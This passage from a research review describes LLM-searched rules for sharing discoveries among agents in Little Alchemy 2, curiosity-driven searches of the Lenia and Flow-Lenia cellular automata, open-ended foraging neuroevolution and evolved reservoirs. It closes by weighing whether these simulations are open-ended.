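Most of the experiments used a simple model of human players instead of LLMs. It favours combinations that seem likely to work and to produce something useful in many other recipes. When it has received anything from others, it has a 50% chance of choosing only from combinations that include a received item.

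#### Searching for a rule

The search began with five baseline programs: no sharing, fixed pairs, dynamic connectivity, a random network, and as much random sharing as the limit allowed. For the first 50 rounds, Gemini 3.0 Flash read these programs and wrote new ones. In each of the next 150 rounds, the search picked an earlier program, favoring high scorers, and showed it to the model along with two unrelated programs. Half the time the task was to write an improvement, and half the time it was to write a fundamentally different strategy. Each program that ran correctly played 30 simulated games, and its average score affected how often the search picked it later.

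The researchers ran the search five times. The best rule from each run beat the strongest baseline by 33% on average, and the best rule overall beat it by 37%. The lead was nearly the same after 300 steps, although the search had used only 150. All ten hand-designed baselines, including several other kinds of network, did much worse.

Giving an LLM access to the agents' knowledge and asking it for a sensible rule produced much of the gain, even without evolution. In five of the ten runs, the model only wrote new rules from the original examples and never refined its own. Across all ten, agents using the best rules found between 85 and 97 elements, compared with 70 for the strongest baseline, so even the weakest run beat it by 21%.

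#### Was it the network or the memories?

A successful rule might still have worked by creating a good network. To test this, Colas and colleagues took the top 20 rules from each of five runs and recorded who sent how many memories to whom at every step. They then replayed this schedule with randomly chosen memories. The average score fell from 88 to 67, about the same as with no sharing. The same change barely affected the 20 worst rules from each run.

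The test shows that the networks created by these rules were useless without a sensible choice of memories, but it does not completely isolate the effect of that choice. Changing the memories also changes what the agents discover, so a schedule based on what they knew before no longer fits them. Some of the loss may come from sending memories to the wrong agent or at the wrong time.

The rules are programs that people can read, unlike a trained neural network. The best rule from the first run sends each agent recipes for items that fewer than a quarter of the group own. It fills the remaining places with failed combinations that the agent might otherwise waste a turn trying. The best rule from the third run divides the agents into four subgroups of two or three. Discoveries from an agent's own subgroup can take up to 16 of its 20 places for the first 60% of the game, and up to eight after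 that. This resembles the pairs and visits of dynamic connectivity, except that the program also chooses what to send, and any unused places go to discoveries from other subgroups from the start.

The paper lists the best rule from the fifth run among those that divide agents into specialised groups, but this rule creates hardly any specialisation. Its group bonus adds the same amount to every recipe an agent might receive, so it leaves their order unchanged. Across about 1,000 independently written rules, those that sent more failures to agents who could repeat them tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.54). The best predictor of a high score was a preference for recent discoveries (0.64). The number of memories received made no difference. Higher scores also went with agents knowing similar things early and different things late, but these correlations were very weak, at around 0.1.

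#### What remains of the case for networks

In this game the baselines scored between 66 and 70, so dynamic connectivity gained at most a few elements over no sharing. The network mattered much more in SAPIENS, where it determined whether groups succeeded often or never. The earlier papers examined how to connect a group, with agents sharing either randomly chosen memories or all of them. The new results suggest that a group can gain much more from choosing what to share.

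These results do not refute Derex and Boyd. The students were paid for their own scores, so they had a reason to copy the leader and abandon other branches. Colas's agents have no individual scores to compare, and the group gets credit for any member's discovery, which removes much of the pressure that led the fully connected students to settle on one branch. The comparison also somewhat favours the programs, because the search spent 200 rounds improving them for this score, while the dynamic network had one fixed setting with visits of 20 steps. SAPIENS had already shown how much such settings can matter.

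The advantage carried over to conditions the search had not used. It was 17% with six agents and 49% with 20, probably because a larger group produces more memories to choose from. It ranged from 12% to 25% when the researchers changed the game, for example by removing some items or giving agents different starting elements. It was 16% with LLM agents, which decided for themselves how to use what they received. This last result is encouraging after the copying problems of 2024, though it is unclear how capable these agents were, because the main text names Gemini 3.0 Flash while the heading above their prompt in the appendix names the older Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite.

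These experiments all used a simple game whose recipes always give the same result. The rules also need central access to everything each agent has and remembers. A simulation can easily provide this, but a company or a scientific field has no such complete record, and people may not want one. Colas and colleagues propose online platforms that would pass information between people based on what each of them knows, without revealing who they are. They note that other researchers have found economic rules in simulation that then worked with human participants. They have not yet tested their own rules on human groups, which may ignore what a program sends them or, like the Montpellier students, copy it too readily.

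## How simulated worlds produce new forms and behaviours

Little Alchemy 2 has a fixed list of items, so even the best group of agents will eventually run out of things to discover. Hamon, Plantec, Nisioti and Léger also worked on simulated worlds with no such list. In some of them, the researchers write only local rules, and anything resembling a creature has to form by itself. In others, they supply the creatures and let evolution or learning shape their behaviour.

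### Lenia and the search for sturdy patterns

The first kind of world is usually a version of Lenia, a cellular automaton that Bert Wang-Chak Chan introduced in 2019. Chan later worked on it with the Bordeaux group. Lenia extends the Game of Life, in which every cell is either alive or dead. A Lenia cell can hold any value from 0 to 1, and each update has three steps:

1. The program takes a weighted average, *x*, of the values around the cell.
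2. A growth function turns *x* into a number between −1 and 1: growth = 2 · exp(−(*μ* − *x*)² / 2*σ*²) − 1.
3. The program adds a small fraction of this number to the cell's value and cuts off anything below 0 or above 1.

A cell grows most when the average of its surroundings equals the preferred level *μ*, and *σ* determines how far that average can differ from *μ* before the cell shrinks. If *μ* is 0.3 and *σ* is 0.05, an average of 0.3 gives a growth of 1, while an average of 0.4 gives −0.73. Most versions add up several rules of this kind.

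Some settings produce compact patterns that look like microscopic organisms and glide across the grid, but most produce patterns that either vanish or spread everywhere. Gliding patterns are fragile because they must grow at the front exactly as fast as they die off at the back, and a collision easily upsets this balance.

Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering sensorimotor agency in cellular automata using diversity search*, automated the search for sturdier ones. They used an algorithm that researchers first developed to model children's curiosity. It sets itself goals, which here are positions on the grid for a pattern to reach within 50 steps:

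1. The program tries 40 random sets of rules and records where each pattern ends up.
2. It picks a target position, usually a little further away than any pattern has reached.
3. It takes the stored rules that came closest and adjusts them by gradient descent, which calculates the small changes to the rules and the starting shape that would bring the pattern nearer to the target. In four rounds out of five it first makes some random changes.
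4. It tests the result with 20 random layouts of obstacles, stores it and returns to step 2, for 120 rounds in all.

Because the obstacles are only in the far half of the grid, the search first finds patterns that move, then ones that move faster, and finally ones that also survive collisions.

Ten curiosity-driven searches produced 1,600 sets of rules, of which 486 gave stable moving patterns. Random search, with the same number of simulations, tried 117,000 sets and found 30. The patterns were then tested against obstacles, as described in the preprint of the same title (Hamon, Etcheverry and colleagues, 2024). Each pattern went through 50 runs of 2,000 steps, with 23 obstacles in random places and another directly in its path, and passed if it was intact at the end of at least 95% of the runs. Of the 486 patterns, 261 passed, compared with 20 of the 30 from random search, which is a higher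 proportion. The 486 are probably not very independent of each other, since each round starts from an earlier success, but nine of the ten searches found at least one pattern that passed. The curiosity-driven searches found many more moving patterns than random search did, and those patterns moved faster.

The researchers then tested the ten best patterns in conditions that the search had not included. Nearly all survived among 48 obstacles, and all survived when cells updated at different times instead of all at once. Fast-moving obstacles and heavy noise often destroyed them.

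These patterns have no sensors, so an obstacle affects them only by deforming them. The obstacle test also measures only survival, so a pattern can pass without steering. When the researchers erased part of a pattern in another experiment, it regrew and changed direction, which is better evidence that the patterns react. The preprint called every stable pattern an "agent", even if it didn't move. The published article reserves "sensorimotor agent" for patterns that also move and pass the obstacle test. This change is sensible because a pattern can hold together without reacting to anything.

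### Flow-Lenia: moving matter instead of creating it

Plantec, Hamon and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-Lenia*, a journal article that extends the prize-winning conference paper, dealt with vanishing and exploding patterns by changing the physics. Flow-Lenia treats a cell's value as an amount of matter, which can move but cannot appear or disappear. It calculates the same growth numbers as Lenia but uses them as a map of how attractive each place is. Matter then flows according to

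flow = (1 − *α*) × pull towards more attractive places + *α* × push away from crowded places

Here *α* depends on how full the cell is. In the experiments it was usually calculated by dividing the cell's matter by a critical amount and squaring the result, up to a maximum of 1. A cell at half the critical amount has an *α* of 0.25, so attraction still dominates. The push takes over only in very full cells.

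The program then moves each cell's matter along the flow. The matter lands as a small square that can overlap several cells, and each of them receives the share that falls on it. Suppose that three cells in a row hold 2, 1 and 0 units, and that the flow carries everything half a cell to the right:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Arriving from cell 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
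| Arriving from cell 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

In Lenia each cell would have grown or shrunk on its own, and nothing would have kept the total at 3.

This makes compact patterns much easier to find. When the researchers ran the same 105 random sets of rules in both systems, most gave compact patterns in Flow-Lenia and empty or exploding ones in Lenia. A simple evolutionary algorithm also produced Flow-Lenia creatures that moved fast in one direction, turned, got past obstacles or followed a chemical trail to its source. When the same algorithm searched Lenia for creatures that moved fast in one direction, it found only exploding patterns. Plantec and colleagues point out that the obstacle results are harder to compare with those of Hamon's search, because a Lenia creature can die in a collision while Flow-Lenia's matter always survives.

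### Species and evolutionary activity

In Lenia, one set of rules governs the whole grid, so creatures that need different rules can never meet. In Flow-Lenia, all matter shares the same 45 basic rules, but each piece carries its own list of weights, which determines how much each rule counts and defines the species it belongs to.

When matter from two species arrives in the same cell, a random draw decides which species' weights the cell takes, and the species with more matter there is more likely to win. In the example above, cell 2 receives 1 unit from cell 1 and keeps 0.5 of its own. If cell 1's species wins, it takes over all 1.5 units. Species can therefore grow by converting each other's matter, and a creature that lets others in may disappear. Mutation comes from random "beams" that change the weights in a patch of 10 by 10 cells.

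Nobody tells these creatures what to achieve, so there is no score to show whether they are evolving. Plantec and colleagues used two existing measures of evolutionary activity. The first adds up the amount of matter each surviving species has held over time. The second counts only gains. Whenever a species' share of all matter rises, it adds

total matter × (new share − old share)²

The first measure is weak evidence of evolution. The total amount of matter in the basic world is constant, so activity would rise by the same amount at every step even if nothing changed. The second measure avoids this problem but gives more weight to sudden takeovers. A species that grows from 10% to 30% in one jump adds 0.04 times the total matter, whereas the same growth in four equal steps adds only 0.01 times the total.

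The researchers ran three kinds of world five times each, for 500,000 steps per run. In the basic world, creatures could grow only at each other's expense. In the second, creatures constantly lost matter and had to find food. In the third, beams regularly removed matter and added new random creatures. Theories about the origin of life suggested that the second and third would be livelier, and they were on both measures. But both measures increase with the amount of matter in a world, which can change in these worlds. When the researchers divided each measure by the total amount of matter, the order reversed, with the basic world highest and the third far below the other two.

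Plantec and colleagues take the corrected figures as a warning that such predictions depend on how a model implements them. But the measure itself may partly explain the result. A species loses its accumulated activity when it dies out, so beams that wipe out species also erase their scores. The definition of species is also a problem, because the smallest difference in weights counts as a new species, while some stable "creatures" contain several species.

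Other results are better evidence of competition. More frequent mutation increased the number of species, but less than proportionally, and the number levelled off over time. When the researchers plotted the weights of all the species that had lived, the plot showed branching trees in which some branches died out.

### Searching for whole ecosystems

In *Exploring Flow-Lenia Universes with a Curiosity-driven AI Scientist* (2025), Michel, Cvjetko and colleagues, including Hamon and Moulin-Frier, combined the two lines of work by using the curious search to look for worlds instead of single creatures. A goal is now a combination of seven numbers: evolutionary activity, the file size of a video of the simulation, and how evenly matter is spread at five scales. The file size is a rough measure of complexity, because repetitive scenes compress well. The program picks a goal at random, finds the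 earlier world that came closest to it, changes that world's settings slightly and runs the new version for 10,000 steps.

To compare the curious search with random search, the researchers divided each of the seven scales into five ranges and counted the combinations that each method reached. The curious search reached 576 and random search 205. Five ranges on seven scales make 78,125 combinations, though many are probably impossible. To people watching the simulations on video, some of the worlds seemed to contain colonies or large patterns that ate smaller ones.

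Michel and colleagues also changed the lottery so that a species' chance of winning a cell depends on how well the local conditions suit it as well as on how much matter it brings. Under this "negotiation rule", a small but well-adapted species can keep its territory. They chose it because it produced the most evolutionary activity of the rules they tested. Averaging the weights of merging matter produced almost none, since nearly every cell became a species of its own that never spread.

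They then reran 40 varied worlds at six sizes and for seven lengths of time, 1,680 simulations in all. In grids six times as wide as the originals, some patterns were larger than an entire original grid. This is an encouraging sign of new forms at larger scales, although the researchers warn that the patterns may be temporary. These grids had 36 times the area of the originals and ended with about four times as many species, averaging about 182 instead of 47.

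### Foragers in a world without resets

Other simulations start with agents that already have bodies and neural networks. Neuroevolution, which improves such networks by variation and selection, usually works in rounds. In each round, the program scores the agents, copies the best ones and resets the world. Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2023), in *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments*, removed the scores and the resets. Thousands of agents look for food on a grid of 200 by 400 cells. An agent that keeps its energy high for long enough produces a child beside it, with a slightly mutated copy of its network, and an agent that runs out of energy dies. Food spreads from existing food, so a population that eats everything destroys its own supply.

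Three of the five runs collapsed after several generations. In the run the researchers analysed in most detail, population and food rose and fell in turn, as with predators and prey. Agents that travelled widely did well at first, while food was plentiful. Later, others began to stay near a patch of food and let it spread, and the two types coexisted. The researchers took 50 agents out of this world and tested each one alone. Nine ate less eagerly when food was abundant than when it was scarce.

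The agents developed this restraint without any reward for it, but this result comes from a world that survived. The collapsed runs show that evolution under these rules often fails to produce restraint in time. One possible explanation for the restraint is that children are born beside their parents and inherit the patch. According to ECOCURL's report, a 2025 follow-up found that agents evolve to give resources to the next generation when they can recognise relatives and tend to stay near them, which supports the idea that family ties matter in such worlds. The group is also preparing a paper on agents that learn a kind of agriculture, collectively changing their surroundings to help useful plants grow.

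This line has also reached other researchers. *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments* (2025), for example, cites the foraging simulation.

### Evolution sets the brain, learning does the rest

In the foraging world, evolution acts on every connection in an agent's network. An animal's genome holds too little information to specify every connection in its brain, so it specifies only general features, and development and learning fill in the details. Léger, Hamon and colleagues modelled this division with two nested loops in *Evolving Reservoirs for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

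In the outer loop, an evolutionary algorithm proposes three settings for a reservoir, which control how strongly its neurons feed back into each other, how strongly they respond to input and how long they retain past information. In the inner loop, the program generates three reservoirs of 100 neurons from these settings, each with different random connections. RL then trains a policy, the part of the agent that chooses actions, for each reservoir. The policy's only input is the activity of the reservoir's neurons, and the reservoir's connections stay fixed. The average reward of the three agents is the score for the settings, and the outer loop moves towards settings that score well. After trying 900 sets, the researchers used the best one to build and train ten new agents.

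They compared these agents with ones that had an ordinary policy and no reservoir:

| Test | Reservoir helped | No improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing or landing without seeing velocities | CartPole, Pendulum, LunarLander | None |
| Moving a simulated body forward | Ant, HalfCheetah, Swimmer | Walker, Hopper |
| Using a reservoir evolved on two other bodies | HalfCheetah, Swimmer | Ant |
| Switching a humanoid between walking and standing up | Both, slightly | None |

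The first row is the clearest success. In CartPole, for instance, an agent must balance a pole on a moving cart, and the pole's position at one moment does not show which way it is falling. With a reservoir, the agents did almost as well as agents that could see the velocities. But this mainly shows that memory helps, because the ordinary policy had none. The researchers found that a policy could get the maximum reward using only the positions from the last two steps. Another researcher's agents, which used a trained memory network, reached similar scores.

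Léger and colleagues suggest that the reservoir gives the moving bodies a rhythm, much as circuits in the nervous system do for walking and swimming. A rhythm may be less useful to Walker and Hopper because they have to keep their balance. Ant worked best with settings that gave the reservoir a longer memory, which may be why reservoirs evolved for the other two bodies did not help it. These explanations are plausible, but the evidence is preliminary.

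### Does any of this count as open-ended?

Flow-Lenia and the foraging world are better candidates for open-endedness than the evolved reservoirs or Hamon's search for sturdy patterns, because the creatures' own interactions determine what survives. The researchers chose every task for the reservoirs, so these are not open-ended, nor were they meant to be. Hamon's search is limited because its goals are positions on a finite grid.

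The question is hard to answer even for these because, as ECOCURL's report acknowledges, there is no general measure. A measure made for a single study can work well for a particular behaviour. In the foraging simulation, once Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier had noticed agents waiting beside food, they could define greediness and test it in small worlds. But a measure of greediness cannot show whether the world will keep producing new behaviours.

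Flow-Lenia uses an existing measure, evolutionary activity, which makes its results easier to compare but does not settle the question either. In the tests by Michel and colleagues, evolutionary activity depended on how often the researchers took measurements. It typically rose quickly at first and much more slowly later, and activity per unit of matter and per step generally fell as worlds became larger and ran for longer. Many worlds went from rapid change to large stable patterns, then broke up into small, chaotic pieces. This is evidence of long and varied change, but not of complexity that keeps growing. The group's wording has also become more cautious. The subtitle of *Flow-Lenia* (2022) included the phrase "towards open-ended evolution", while the 2025 article's subtitle refers to "emergent evolutionary dynamics".

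A newer approach uses AI models that connect images with language to help decide what to look for. Hamon worked on *Expedition & Expansion* (2025), in which such a model describes patterns that do not yet exist and the search then tries to create them. Outside the group, Kumar, Lu and colleagues also used such models in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life With Foundation Models* (2025), to replace much of the manual trial and error in finding lifelike simulations. These models could recognise kinds of novelty that file sizes and activity scores miss. However, they learned from pictures and descriptions made by people, so they may favour patterns that resemble familiar things over forms that nobody has a word for.
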